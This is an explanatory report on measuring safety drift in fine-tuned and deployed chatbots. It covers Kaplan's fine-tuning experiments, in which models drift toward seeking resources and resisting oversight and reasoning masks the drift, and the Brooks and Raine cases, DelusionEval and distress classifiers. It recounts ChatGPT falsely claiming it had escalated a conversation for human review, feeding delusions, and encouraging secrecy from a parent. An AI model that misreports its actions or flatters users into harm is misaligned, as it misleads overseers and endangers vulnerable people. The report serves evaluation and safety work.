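Kaplan used fine-tuning to create drift of known strength. He trained two small open models, Qwen3.5-9B and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, on 6,000 medical questions with answers. One version of each model was trained only on correct advice. For the other versions, he replaced a rising share of the answers with subtly harmful ones, up to 100%. The questions and the amount of training stayed the same. He compared each version with the one trained on correct advice rather than the original model, so that the side effects of fine-tuning would not distort the result.

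Qwen can reason in writing before it answers, and a setting switches this off. Llama 3.1 8B has no reasoning phase. Both models answered three batteries, or sets of questions:

| Battery | What counts as an aligned answer | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Self-interest | Declining resources, access or autonomy that the task does not need | 30 questions in six wordings each |
| Oversight acceptance | Accepting being stopped or modified | 30 questions in six wordings each |
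| Harmful requests | Refusing | 35 questions in one wording each |

An AI judge, Llama 3.3 70B, labelled each answer as aligned or not. Drift is the change in the share of aligned answers, in percentage points. Kaplan describes the judge as coming from a different model family than both tested models, but it is a larger model from the same family as one of them, Llama 3.1 8B. This probably matters little, because a second judge from another developer, which graded answers from 1 to 7, gave similar results.

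### Separating drift from noise

Kaplan compared the versions question by question. Some questions tend to elicit the behaviour being measured from every model and others from none, and comparing answers to the same question removes much of this variation.

Every model also answered each question twice. This provides a null test, because any difference between the two sets of answers is noise. Across 40 combinations of model version and setting, the two sets of self-interest answers typically differed by about 3 points. The statistical test gave a false alarm in 2 of the 40 cases, matching the expected rate of 5%. A null test can also expose faults in the experiment. In an earlier study of cheaper ways to run models, *A Calibrated Instrument for Measuring How Inference Optimizations Affect Output Quality* (Kaplan, 2026), a comparison that should have shown no difference helped reveal two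 software errors that would otherwise have looked like a loss of quality.

To measure how consistent the judge was, Kaplan had it label 600 answers a second time, and it gave the same label 98.5% of the time. The judge's inconsistency accounted for only 2 to 16% of the variability in the comparisons, and most of the rest came from the models' own randomness. A perfectly consistent judge would therefore narrow the margin of error by at most 8%, while doubling the number of questions would narrow it by about 29%.

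An AI judge can be consistent and still be wrong. Schreiber and Goldstein found that one judge gave identical scores 94% of the time when it regraded answers, but it agreed only moderately with another company's model. Kaplan argues that a judge's errors cancel out if it grades both versions the same way. This is true if the judge is too strict or too lenient by a fixed amount, but not if it misses a fixed share of bad answers. His judge flagged only 77% of known harmful medical answers, so it would measure a true rise of 10 percentage points in harmful answers as less than 8. Changing the judge between tests is riskier, because differences between the judges could look like drift in the model. Kaplan recommends keeping every answer so that a better judge can regrade the old ones later.

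He used the measured noise to calculate the smallest drift that each comparison would detect 80% of the time. This was about 3 points for Qwen's self-interest answers with reasoning on. It was 6.5 to 11 points on self-interest and oversight for Qwen with reasoning off and for Llama, and 11 to 23 points for harmful requests.

When Kaplan found no drift in a comparison, he reported how large a drift he could have missed. For example, he placed 100 harmful medical exchanges in Qwen's conversation before each question, without any training. Qwen's self-interest answers moved by less than 1 point, and a drift of more than 2.5 points was unlikely.

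### Which behaviour changed

Training Qwen entirely on harmful advice lowered its share of aligned self-interest answers from 96.6% to 84.5% with reasoning on. Refusals of harmful requests fell from 78.6% to 62.3%. Acceptance of oversight fell by 2.7 points, too little to count as a clear change. Training on risky financial advice also made self-interest answers worse, by 41 points in Llama but only 6 in Qwen with reasoning on. The Qwen result was marginal.

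Even fine-tuning on correct medical advice lowered the share of harmful requests that the models refused, by 19 percentage points for Llama and 31 for Qwen with reasoning off, compared with the original models. Kaplan had not planned these comparisons, but they agree with the 2023 finding about harmless data. A clinic that fine-tunes a chatbot on its own leaflets should therefore repeat its safety tests even if every leaflet is accurate.

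A single overall score can hide such changes. In a preliminary run, Kaplan tested seven kinds of behaviour with a few questions each. Alignment scores fell by about 18 points on self-interest questions and about 16 on oversight questions, but the overall score fell by only 2.6 points, which was within the noise. If the other five kinds of behaviour had stayed the same and all seven had counted equally, the overall score would have fallen by only about 5 points.

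Researchers who pick out the largest changes after seeing the results tend to overestimate those changes. Kaplan therefore wrote new questions for the main experiment, and the self-interest effect shrank from 18 points to 12.

Domingues and colleagues found the same weakness on a larger scale. They measured eight behaviours in 104 fine-tuned models and gave each model a single score on the eight well-known questions. The single score tracked total change well, but 68% of model pairs with identical scores differed substantially on at least one behaviour, most often deception. Models trained on insecure code scored zero on average on the eight questions, although their answers had become more discriminatory. This is another reason to group a regression set by type of risk and require each group to pass separately.

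### How reasoning hid the drift

With reasoning on, Qwen seemed to resist the harmful training until it made up more than three-quarters of the data. Kaplan then switched the reasoning off and tested the same fine-tuned models again:

| Harmful share of training answers | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Self-interest drift, Qwen with reasoning | 0.0 | −0.9 | −1.2 | −8.7 | −12.1 |
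| Self-interest drift, Qwen without reasoning | −4.7 | −15.0 | −30.4 | −36.1 | −42.9 |
| Self-interest drift, Llama | – | – | −18.6 | −26.5 | −30.6 |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 0% | 2% | 4% | 7% |
| Harmful medical answers, Qwen without reasoning | 8% | 25% | 42% | 51% | 54% |

With reasoning on, the model trained on 75% harmful data probably drifted by no more than about 3 points, but with reasoning off it drifted by 30. Kaplan ran some of the reasoning tests on different servers, which could shift results by up to 3 points, far too little to explain the gap. The drift of 4.7 points at 25% harmful data could be noise, but drift clearly increased as the harmful share rose from there. Readings of Qwen's internal state also changed steadily as the harmful share rose, so the training had evidently changed the model even where its answers with reasoning on looked normal.

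A little reasoning hid most of the drift in the model trained on 75% harmful data. In a separate run, that model drifted by 21 points with no reasoning but by only 5 with up to 256 tokens of reasoning (about 200 words), even though the limit usually cut the reasoning off before it was finished. For the model trained only on harmful advice, reasoning under the same limit halved the drift from 40 points to 20, and longer reasoning never brought it below about 16.

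Kaplan found no sign that the model was concealing bad intentions, since misaligned reasoning followed by an aligned answer occurred in under 2% of replies. One possible explanation is that the training examples contained no reasoning and so mainly changed how the model answers directly. Another is that the original safety training has more influence when the model thinks first. Replacing the reasoning with repeated dots or a stock sentence also seemed to hide some of the drift, which fell from 23 points to 15, but this result is uncertain. Reasoning also raised every version's share of aligned answers, and there is less room for differences to show near the top of the scale, but this can't account for a gap of 30 points.

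Reasoning can make a model's answers less safe. In *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs*, Latif, Dailey and colleagues (2026) sent harmful requests to Qwen3 models of four sizes with reasoning on and off. Reasoning raised the share of unsafe answers at every size, by 1.7 to 9.1 percentage points, though the smallest increase may be due to chance. *One Model, Two Modes* (2026) also found that models that process both images and text were more vulnerable in reasoning mode.

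In *SIGMA* (2026), by contrast, a model trained to reason about safety did worse on two or three of four tests when the researchers turned its reasoning off. The studies used different models and questions, so testers can't assume either setting is safer and need to try both.

### How far the results apply

Kaplan caused the drift on purpose, and few ordinary updates would contain so much harmful advice, so the experiment shows what a test can detect or miss but not how often real updates cause such drift. Both models are tiny compared with the leading commercial ones, and nobody knows whether reasoning would hide drift in those as it did here. The results for most shares of harmful advice come from a single training run each, although Kaplan repeated the 75% and 100% runs for Qwen and got similar results.

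The questions also look like test questions, and two AI judges rated them on average 6 out of 7 for how likely they were to come from a test. This probably did not distort the results, because the most test-like self-interest questions showed no less drift than the others. But Kaplan did not study a model that behaves well only because it recognises a test. The main batteries also did not cover sycophancy or conversations with users in distress, so a deployer of a wellbeing chatbot could use his method but would have to write its own questions.

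### Reasoning settings in live services

Reasoning costs money and makes users wait, so operators often shorten it or switch it off. If an operator tests a health chatbot with full reasoning and later reduces it, the test results may no longer apply, even though the weights and system prompt are the same.

Anthropic's decision in March 2026 to lower Claude Code's default reasoning level was a change of this kind, although users complained about quality rather than safety. Anthropic's internal tests had shown only slightly worse results at the lower setting. Most users kept the new default even after Anthropic made the setting easier to see, and Fortune (2026) reported that some paying users of other Claude products could not change it. A default can therefore determine how safe a chatbot is for most of its users.

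Some models adjust how much they reason, and pinning a version does not keep that amount constant. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) describes tests of a Claude model whose weights, according to Anthropic, do not change. In June the model reasoned before 59% of its answers. In a later configuration meant to reproduce the June results, it reasoned before all of them. Deployers who want to explain a change in behaviour should log how much the model reasoned as well as which version replied.

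A deployer should treat a new reasoning setting as an update and rerun its safety tests with that setting. Testing with reasoning off is useful even if users always get reasoning, because it can reveal a side effect of fine-tuning that reasoning hides. A deployer that fine-tunes its own model can also copy Kaplan's comparison by training a second version without the doubtful part of the data.

Testers also have to decide how to handle replies that run out of tokens before reaching an answer. Kaplan discarded these replies and asked again in the main experiments, but a later experiment suggested that this had hidden part of the drift, because the longest reasoning led to somewhat worse answers.

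Running thousands of questions every day would be expensive, so testers need a cheap check that shows when a full run is needed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes one that uses far fewer tokens than model equality testing. It requests a single token and tracks changes over time in the probabilities the model assigns to possible tokens. The researchers monitored 189 API endpoints from 10 providers every hour for more than four months and concluded that undisclosed changes were pervasive.

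## Long personal conversations and changing use

Kaplan deliberately changed his models and kept the questions the same, but in everyday use people can bring more serious problems to an unchanged chatbot and talk to it for longer. When OpenAI explained the sycophantic GPT-4o update in May 2025, it said people had started to use ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had not seen as much even a year earlier. That August, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) listed life advice, coaching and support among these uses.

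Personal conversations with an AI system can go on for weeks. THE Journal (2025) reported that OpenAI had acknowledged its safeguards work well in short conversations but can become less reliable in long ones. TechRadar's *ChatGPT is getting better at knowing when you need real human support* repeats OpenAI's example, in which ChatGPT offers a hotline number when a user first talks of suicide but much later gives a reply that its safeguards should have prevented. A test with only a single question about suicide would not find this fault.

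One likely reason is that a language model bases each reply on the conversation so far. A 1,000-word system prompt may be most of the model's input in the first exchange, but it is only about 1% after 100,000 words of conversation. The rest is the user's ideas and the chatbot's earlier replies to them.

### Allan Brooks's three weeks with ChatGPT

Allan Brooks, a Canadian who ran a small business, had no history of mental illness. In May 2025 he spent 300 hours over about three weeks in a ChatGPT conversation that ran to more than a million words, according to Nolan (2025), in *An ex-OpenAI researcher's study of a million-word ChatGPT conversation*. He averaged roughly 14 hours a day. OpenAI had withdrawn the sycophantic update at the end of April, so Brooks was presumably talking to the older version of GPT-4o that had replaced it.

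Steven Adler, who had worked on safety at OpenAI for four years, analysed the transcripts with Brooks's permission. In *Practical tips for reducing chatbot psychosis*, Adler (2025) describes how ChatGPT persuaded Brooks that the fate of the world was in his hands and that he had discovered critical weaknesses in the internet. ChatGPT treated signals from his future self as evidence that he couldn't die. It also encouraged him to build a tractor beam and a personal energy shield, and urged him to warn the US National Security Agency.

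Brooks broke free with help from another chatbot, Google's Gemini. He then told ChatGPT that someone needed to report the episode to OpenAI. ChatGPT replied that it would "escalate this conversation internally right now". When he doubted this, it claimed that his words of distress had automatically triggered a critical flag and that it had added another manually. Hours later it told him that the conversation was "marked for human review as a high-severity incident".

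None of this was true. ChatGPT can't request a human review, and it can't tell whether an automatic system has flagged a conversation. Its claims were so convincing that Adler, who knew how the system worked, asked OpenAI whether ChatGPT had gained the ability since he left. OpenAI confirmed that it had not. False claims like these interfere with monitoring, because a user who believes the company already has their report has little reason to send a real one.

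Brooks wrote to OpenAI's support team. After some automated messages, he received a personal reply explaining how to change the name ChatGPT called him and what it remembered. He answered that he was reporting psychological harm and asked for the Trust & Safety or legal team. The next reply was a general message about hallucination that suggested giving bad answers a thumbs-down. A third report, with files of excerpts, was no more successful. OpenAI told Nolan that the conversations involved an earlier version of ChatGPT and that it had since improved how the chatbot responds to people in distress.

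### What OpenAI's classifiers flagged afterwards

In March 2025, two months before Brooks's conversation, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published a set of classifiers for studying the emotional side of chatbot use. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being* (2025), which introduced them, describes such classifiers as imperfect but efficient for analysing conversations at scale. Adler ran some of them on parts of the transcript. In one sample of 200 messages, they flagged more than 85% of ChatGPT's messages for "unwavering agreement" with the user and more than 90% for affirming that the user was unique, according to *Ex-OpenAI researcher dissects one of ChatGPT's delusional spirals* (Zeff, 2025).

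These percentages would be more informative next to figures for ordinary conversations, because a classifier that looks for agreement may also flag ChatGPT for confirming that a spreadsheet formula is correct. Even so, a service could send an alert based on the share of flagged replies in a conversation, not on each flagged reply. If, hypothetically, the classifier flags 10% of replies in a typical conversation, one flagged reply means almost nothing, but 85 in 100 would stand out.

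Adler produced the flags months later, so they do not prove that anyone at OpenAI had them in May. Adler told Nolan that OpenAI had classifiers capable of detecting the problem but that the signal was "disconnected from the rest of the safety loop". Most likely, OpenAI had built a suitable tool but wasn't running it on live conversations, although the remark could also mean that the company ignored its flags. Zeff points out that OpenAI had called the work with MIT a first step and had not committed to using the tools in practice. Landymore, in *Former OpenAI Employee Horrified by How ChatGPT Is Driving Users Into Psychosis*, adds that OpenAI had not said whether it was using them. The New York Times reported that the company was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress that spring.

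Running several classifiers on every message from hundreds of millions of people would be expensive. But 300 hours in three weeks is unusual enough to find without a classifier, so a company could start by checking only its longest conversations. Many of those would be harmless programming sessions or novels, which a classifier could set aside. Adler also recommends searching conversations by concept rather than keyword, staffing support teams properly and encouraging users to start new chats more often. A new chat removes the old text from the model's input, although ChatGPT's memory may bring some of it back.

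### Testing models on real transcripts

One conversation can't show whether newer models would do better in the same situation. The Princeton audit used simulated users and only 20 turns. *DelusionEval* instead uses the chats of 18 people who reported delusions and psychological harm, some of whom Brooks helped the researchers to find. Moore and colleagues turned the transcripts into tests as follows:

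1. They selected stretches of up to 20 messages in which the original chatbot had shown a particular behaviour, such as endorsing a delusion. Software and eight reviewers removed identifying details.
2. They gave the model under test the real conversation up to one of the user's messages and had it write the next reply.
3. An AI judge, GPT-5.1, scored the reply from 0 to 10 for that behaviour. A score above a set cutoff counted as a yes.
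4. They discarded the reply and repeated the test at the user's next message, again using the original transcript.

The test set contains 589 different stretches of conversation and covers 16 behaviours in five groups. Three groups are sycophancy, delusional replies and relationship behaviour, such as expressing romantic feelings for the user. The other two concern self-harm and violence, which the chatbot may either help with or discourage. A model's score for behaviour *a* is the share of its replies that show it:

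$$S_a = \frac{\sum_{h}\sum_{u} s_{a,h,u}}{\sum_{h} U_h}$$

Here *s* is 1 if the reply to user message *u* in stretch *h* shows the behaviour and 0 if it does not, and *U* is the number of replies tested in that stretch. The following table gives the results for the original chats and two of the models:

| Share of replies | Original chats | GPT-4o, replayed | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delusional | 86.2% | 50.3% | 15.6% |
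| Sycophantic | 62.2% | 35.5% | about 21% |
| Relationship | 67.0% | 36.0% | 11.1% |
| Helping with harm | 11.7% | 6.7% | under 1% |

The original chats look worst partly because Moore and colleagues chose them for their bad replies. At least 64% of those replies came from GPT-4o, yet GPT-4o did much better when it answered the same messages again. The fairest measure of progress is therefore the difference between the replayed GPT-4o and GPT-5.4, which is still large. GPT-5.4 discouraged harm in 63.2% of the relevant replies, compared with 25.0% in the original chats.

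Progress was uneven. The older GPT-4 Turbo gave delusional replies 32.3% of the time, less often than GPT-4o, so OpenAI's models got worse before they improved. The rate was 64.1% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and about 70% for a version of xAI's Grok 4.20 without reasoning. Among Anthropic's models, the large Claude Opus 4.7 showed relationship behaviour 27.0% of the time, compared with 13.6% for the small Claude Haiku 4.5. The small Qwen3.5-9B rarely gave delusional or sycophantic replies, but it discouraged harm only 5.0% of the time, so a model can avoid feeding a delusion and still do little for a user who mentions suicide.

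More reasoning made little difference. For GPT-5.4, it lowered the delusional share by 2.6 points, which could be due to chance. A larger Qwen model often reached a harmful reply by treating the conversation as fiction in its reasoning. In one case, it wrote that it shouldn't claim to be sentient in a scientific sense, but that "within the narrative" it was alive through the user's love.

### The effect of a longer conversation

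Moore and colleagues also tested OpenAI's admission about long conversations by adding earlier messages from the same chat before the test. With 350 extra messages, failures to discourage self-harm when a user expressed suicidal thoughts rose from 30.0% to 41.1%. GPT-5.4 also gave more delusional replies and discouraged violence less often as the history grew.

A model might do worse in a longer transcript only because it copies the bad replies already there. The researchers therefore accounted for how often the original chatbot had already shown the same behaviour. Each additional 100 messages still raised the share of delusional replies by about 4 points and relationship behaviour by about 6, and lowered the share that discouraged harm by about 4. Length had no clear effect on sycophancy or help with harm. Length therefore seems to matter in itself, at least up to a few hundred messages,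 though Brooks's conversation was far longer than any in this test.

The judge agreed with human graders on 77.9% of individual replies, so differences of a few points between models mean little. It also comes from the same company as the GPT-5.4 models, which may have helped their scores. The 18 participants contributed between 3 and 99 stretches of conversation each, although removing any one participant did not reverse the main comparisons. The percentages also don't estimate how often a model behaves this way in real use, because a more careful model might have changed the direction of the conversation long before the tested message, while a memory feature, which the test leaves out, might have made a model's replies worse.

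OpenAI has tried several remedies, including reminders to take a break during long sessions. It also admitted that GPT-4o had sometimes failed to recognise signs of delusion or emotional dependency. In October 2025 it reported that an updated GPT-5 was over 95% reliable in long, difficult conversations, according to The Decoder. That figure is hard to compare with the results of *DelusionEval*, which tested a later model but used different conversations and its own standard. For example, a sympathetic reply that doesn't argue against self-harm may satisfy OpenAI's rules but count in *DelusionEval* as a failure to discourage it.

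A newer remedy deals with warning signs spread over several chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short factual notes that a specially trained model writes about earlier signs of danger. ChatGPT keeps them for a limited time and uses them only when they are relevant to a serious safety concern. In tests of GPT-5.5 Instant across several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% in cases of suicide and self-harm and by 52% in cases of harm to others. In long single conversations, OpenAI's updates improved safe responses by 50% and 16% respectively.

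The post gives no starting rates, so an improvement of 50% could mean a rise from 60% to 90% or from 20% to 30%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contain mistakes, and a mistaken note could make ChatGPT respond to a user with needless caution. The work covers only self-harm and harm to others, so it might never apply to a user like Brooks, who believed that he had to save the world.

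### Noticing new uses without reading every chat

These remedies address dangers that OpenAI already knew about. To discover new uses of a chatbot, a developer has to look at what people talk about with it, but nobody can read millions of private conversations. Anthropic's tool for this, Clio, uses language models to read the conversations and gives researchers only summaries of groups of similar conversations.

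In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) first used a small model to discard conversations that were irrelevant to their question, such as purely technical ones, and those in which the user had malicious aims. A larger model, Claude Opus 4.5, rated the rest for several kinds of risk, then wrote a short description of the relevant behaviour in each. Another program converted each description into a list of numbers representing its meaning, and grouped descriptions whose numbers were close together. A language model then summarised each group, with illustrative phrases but no verbatim quotes.

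The groups in this study contained about 55 conversations on average. A tool like this also has to leave out very small groups, because a summary of two or three unusual conversations could identify someone. This means it may miss a harm that has affected only a few people, so it can't replace classifiers that detect individual users at risk.

Groups of conversations show changes in use better than individual flags do. A developer can repeat the analysis every month and compare the groups' sizes. If conversations about leaving a partner grow from 0.5% to 2% of the total, engineers can add such conversations to the regression set, even if no user has complained and no classifier exists for the subject. If OpenAI had tracked topics this way in 2024, it could have seen the growth in personal advice as it happened, though it would still have had to decide that the growth mattered.

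### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

Sharma and colleagues, most of whom worked at Anthropic or the University of Toronto, applied this method to 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from December 12 to 19, 2025. They wanted to know how often a chatbot might leave people less in charge of their own lives, and looked for three patterns:

- **Reality distortion:** the chatbot encourages false beliefs, for example by confirming that the user's colleagues are spying on him.
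- **Value judgement distortion:** the user lets the chatbot decide what is right or wrong, or whether a partner is a bad person.
- **Action distortion:** the user hands over personal decisions, for example by sending a message to a partner exactly as the chatbot wrote it.

The ratings measure potential, because a transcript rarely shows what a person truly values or what they did afterwards. Severe potential for reality distortion appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. Severe potential for each of the other two was rarer, but still appeared in more than one in 10,000 conversations. About one in 300 conversations involved a severely vulnerable user, such as someone in an acute crisis. Sharma and colleagues calculate that, at these rates, a service with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 a day with severe potential for reality distortion and 300,000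 with a severely vulnerable user.

Some transcripts also contained evidence of actual harm. In 0.048% of conversations, users had apparently adopted a false belief, and some had acted on it by ending relationships or confronting supposed conspirators. In 0.018%, they had acted against their own values. Some of these users had sent a message written by Claude and immediately regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The true rates are probably higher, because few people return to a chat to report how things turned out.

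The worst cases resemble Brooks's. In one group, Claude confirmed stories of persecution over 30 to 50 or more exchanges, using words such as "CONFIRMED" and "SMOKING GUN". In most of the groups involving reality distortion, the conversations escalated as users built on each confirmation. Value judgement distortion usually stayed at the same level, with users returning for one verdict after another.

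The rates depend on how well Claude Opus 4.5 judged the conversations. More than 95% of its ratings were within one level of a human's, but this is a lenient standard on a scale of none, mild, moderate and severe. A program that rated everything "mild" would be within one level of every human rating except "severe". The screening step also missed about a tenth of the conversations with moderate or severe ratings. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating the rates as precise.

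### Users, models or ratings

Sharma and colleagues also looked for a trend in more than 500,000 interactions that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. They used this separate sample because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time. The share of rated interactions with moderate or severe disempowerment potential rose over the year, with a sharp increase around June 2025. Signs of actual harm also increased that summer, then declined towards the end of the period. The researchers used the same classification prompts for every month, so a change in grading is unlikely to explain these shifts.

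A change in what people talk about can raise the overall rate without any change in the model. The overall rate is the sum, over all topics, of each topic's share of conversations multiplied by the rate within that topic:

$$\text{overall rate} = \sum_k \text{share}_k \times \text{rate}_k$$

In the December sample, about 8% of conversations on relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential, compared with under 1% in software development. If relationship and lifestyle conversations made up 10% of the total and the rate for all others were 1% (both invented figures), the overall rate would be 0.8% + 0.9% = 1.7%. Doubling their share to 20% would raise the overall rate to 2.4%, even if Claude answered every question as it did before.

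This explanation fits part of the trend, because all six of the riskiest topics became more common among the rated conversations. But the rates within those topics also rose, so the change in topics can't explain the whole trend.

Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4 may have contributed to the increase, which roughly coincided with their release. But if the new models had been the only cause, the rate should have jumped when they came out rather than rising gradually over several months. Users may also have become more willing to confide in Claude as they got used to it. That would help explain why the share of visibly vulnerable users increased substantially, since Sharma and colleagues doubt that people's lives had become that much harder within a year.

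The people giving ratings may also have changed. Suppose users rate 1,000 conversations a month, 50 of them worrying. A better model then makes fewer programming mistakes, so the number of other ratings falls from 950 to 475. The worrying share rises from 5% to 9.5%, even though the number of worrying conversations is the same. This makes the trend weak evidence about Claude's users in general and even weaker evidence about any one model.

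The ratings would not have alerted anyone to a problem. For all three patterns, conversations with moderate or severe potential received a larger share of thumbs-up than average. Users who had adopted a false belief also gave more positive ratings than average, while those who had handed over a judgement or an action and shown signs of harm gave fewer. As with the GPT-4o update, people mostly objected when they recognised what had gone wrong.

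A developer can separate these explanations with better data. A random sample of conversations each month would remove the effect of who chooses to give ratings. Engineers can isolate the model's effect by replaying the same past conversations to the old and new versions, as *DelusionEval* does, or by running an A/B test for a few weeks. The A/B test is slower and exposes users to any new fault, but it shows how they react to the model over a long conversation, which a replay with fixed messages can't.

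## How ChatGPT detects distress and alerts people

Grouping conversations by topic can show that more people are confiding in a chatbot, but it doesn't help any individual user. To help someone in danger, the service has to find them among hundreds of millions of users and act while the conversation is still going on. OpenAI was not yet doing this in the spring of 2025. By the end of October it had defined several kinds of distress, estimated how many users showed them and begun alerting parents. In May 2026 it also began alerting people chosen by adult users.

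### Defining distress

Before a classifier can look for distress, someone has to define it. OpenAI calls its definitions taxonomies. They are detailed guides that describe the features of a sensitive conversation and the replies ChatGPT should and should not give. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) covers three subjects:

- Severe mental health symptoms include signs of psychosis and mania, as well as milder signs such as an isolated delusion.
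- Suicide and self-harm include suicidal thoughts, plans and intent, even when a user only hints at them.
- Emotional reliance means an exclusive attachment to ChatGPT at the expense of the user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The guide distinguishes this from healthy use.

OpenAI began its mental health work with psychosis and mania because they are relatively common emergencies with intense symptoms. It left out depression because its suicide work already covered the most acute form. A depressed user who never hints at suicide or self-harm may therefore fit none of the definitions.

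OpenAI defines a type of harm, measures it in tests and real conversations, asks outside experts to check the definition, retrains the model or changes the product, and then measures again. More than 170 clinicians wrote ideal responses, rated the model's replies or gave general advice.

OpenAI uses the same taxonomies to train the model and to grade it. This keeps training and grading consistent, but it also makes mistakes in a taxonomy hard to detect. If a taxonomy left out something that people in crisis need, the model would not learn to provide it, and grading would not show that it was missing.

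### How many users show signs of distress

In October 2025 OpenAI published these estimates:

| Sign | Share of weekly users | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 0.05% |
| Possible psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 0.01% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 0.03% |

The two figures for suicide use different definitions. The share of users counts only explicit signs of planning or intent, while the share of messages also counts implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without a plan. Some users show more than one kind of distress, so the rows can't be added together.

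About 800 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, so 0.15% was about 1.2 million people. NPR's *She told no one about her agony except ChatGPT* (2026) put the number at over 1.35 million, based on 900 million users. In September 2026 OpenAI claimed more than 1 billion weekly users, which would mean 1.5 million people if the share had stayed the same. Nobody outside the company knows whether the share has changed, because OpenAI's posts on distress from May 2026 did not update the estimates.

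OpenAI warns that the estimates may change materially as its methods improve. When something is this rare, even a good classifier can distort the count. If no users were suicidal but the classifier wrongly flagged one in 1,000, the apparent rate would be 0.1%, two-thirds of the published 0.15%. People who hide their plans have the opposite effect, making the estimate too low. OpenAI did not publish its classifiers' error rates with the estimates, so the published figure is best treated as a rough indication that more than a million people a week may be at risk.

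### Real conversations and hard tests

OpenAI also measured how well ChatGPT responded to these users. It compared the October 3 update of GPT-5 with the August 15 version in real conversations and in tests that used difficult conversations. Clinicians separately compared the updated model's responses with those of GPT-4o.

| Subject | Fall in poor responses, real conversations | Compliant responses in hard tests, August and October | Fall in poor responses compared with GPT-4o, rated by clinicians |
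|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and similar symptoms | 65% | 27% and 92% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 65% | 77% and 91% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | about 80% | 50% and 97% | 42% |

A poor response here is any that does not fully comply with the taxonomy, whether dangerous or only slightly off. The reductions in poor responses in real conversations are relative, and OpenAI again gives no starting rates. For suicide and self-harm, the reduction also reflects other safeguards that OpenAI introduced with the new model.

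The hard tests can't supply the missing rates, because OpenAI chose conversations that were likely to produce bad replies. Failures are common enough in such tests to make them useful for comparing versions, but the tests can exaggerate progress. On psychosis and mania, failures fell by 89% in the hard test, from 73% to 8%, and by 65% in real conversations.

The clinicians reviewed more than 1,800 responses and saw a smaller improvement than the automated graders did. This gap is a reason for caution about the automated scores, because the clinicians' ratings are the closest thing to an independent check. It doesn't prove that the scores are inflated, since the clinicians' review used a different comparison model and different conversations.

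The clinicians agreed on whether a response was desirable 71% to 77% of the time. If they rejected about half the responses, chance alone would produce 50% agreement, so theirs was 42% to 54% of the way from chance to perfect. An automated score of 97% means that the model follows OpenAI's guide closely, but since the clinicians disagreed on roughly one response in four, some of them might not consider that good care.

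OpenAI's newer figures for suicide and self-harm, including the 50% improvement in long conversations described earlier, also come from hard tests. Williams and colleagues measured real use more recently and found that unhealthy emotional reliance rose after the release of GPT-5.4, which suggests that a later model can undo part of an earlier improvement.

### The base-rate problem

Measuring distress across all users is easier than deciding which users need help. Because so few users are in distress, most flags are likely to be false.

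Suppose a classifier checks 800 million weekly users for signs of suicidal planning, and OpenAI's 0.15% is correct. Assume also that the classifier has a recall of 90% and wrongly flags 1% of the users who are not at risk. OpenAI has not published either rate for its own system. With prevalence *π*, recall *r* and false positive rate *f*, the precision is

$$\frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi) f} = \frac{0.0015 \times 0.9}{0.0015 \times 0.9 + 0.9985 \times 0.01} \approx 0.12$$

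The classifier would correctly flag about 1.08 million people and wrongly flag about 8 million, so 12% of the flags would be correct. If human reviewers spent five minutes on each of the 9 million flags (another assumption), they would need about 756,000 hours a week, which is the work of nearly 19,000 full-time reviewers. With a billion users, about 23,600 reviewers would be needed.

OpenAI could raise the threshold. The error rates in this table are invented, but they show the kind of trade-off involved:

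| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Weekly flags | Precision | At-risk users missed | Reviewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 1% | 9.1 million | 12% | 120,000 | 18,900 |
| Medium | 75% | 0.2% | 2.5 million | 36% | 300,000 | 5,200 |
| High | 60% | 0.05% | 1.1 million | 64% | 480,000 | 2,300 |

Raising the threshold from low to high cuts the reviewers' work by almost 90%, but the service then misses another 360,000 at-risk people every week.

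A second automated check could reduce this trade-off. If a slower, more accurate model rechecked the 9 million flagged cases, discarding 95% of the false flags and keeping 90% of the real ones, about 1.4 million cases would remain, 71% of them real. About 2,900 reviewers could handle them. This works only if the two models make different mistakes. If both tend to mistake song lyrics for suicide notes, the second check would remove far fewer false flags.

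The right threshold also depends on what happens after the flag. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when a person is at risk and *C* the cost of acting when the person is not. Acting is worthwhile if the probability *p* that the flag is real satisfies

$$p > \frac{C}{B + C}$$

Showing a hotline number to someone who doesn't need it does very little harm, but needlessly messaging their mother does more. A sensible service would therefore use a low threshold for showing the number and a much higher one for contacting another person. If helping one person is worth showing the number needlessly to 99 others, the service should show it whenever the probability that the user needs help exceeds 1%. If helping one person justifies only three needless messages to someone's mother, that probability has to exceed 25% before the service contacts her.

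### The Raine family's allegations

Even if a company sets its threshold well, a flag doesn't help unless it leads to action. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His family alleges in a lawsuit against OpenAI that flags in his case led to no action.

According to the family's *First Amended Complaint*, OpenAI's moderation system scored all their son's messages and images for signs of self-harm. It flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with a confidence above 50% and 23 above 90%. Flagged messages rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April 2025. The family says OpenAI never stopped a conversation, although ChatGPT already refused requests for copyrighted text. They also quote a reply in which ChatGPT called it "honestly wise" not to tell his mother about his pain.

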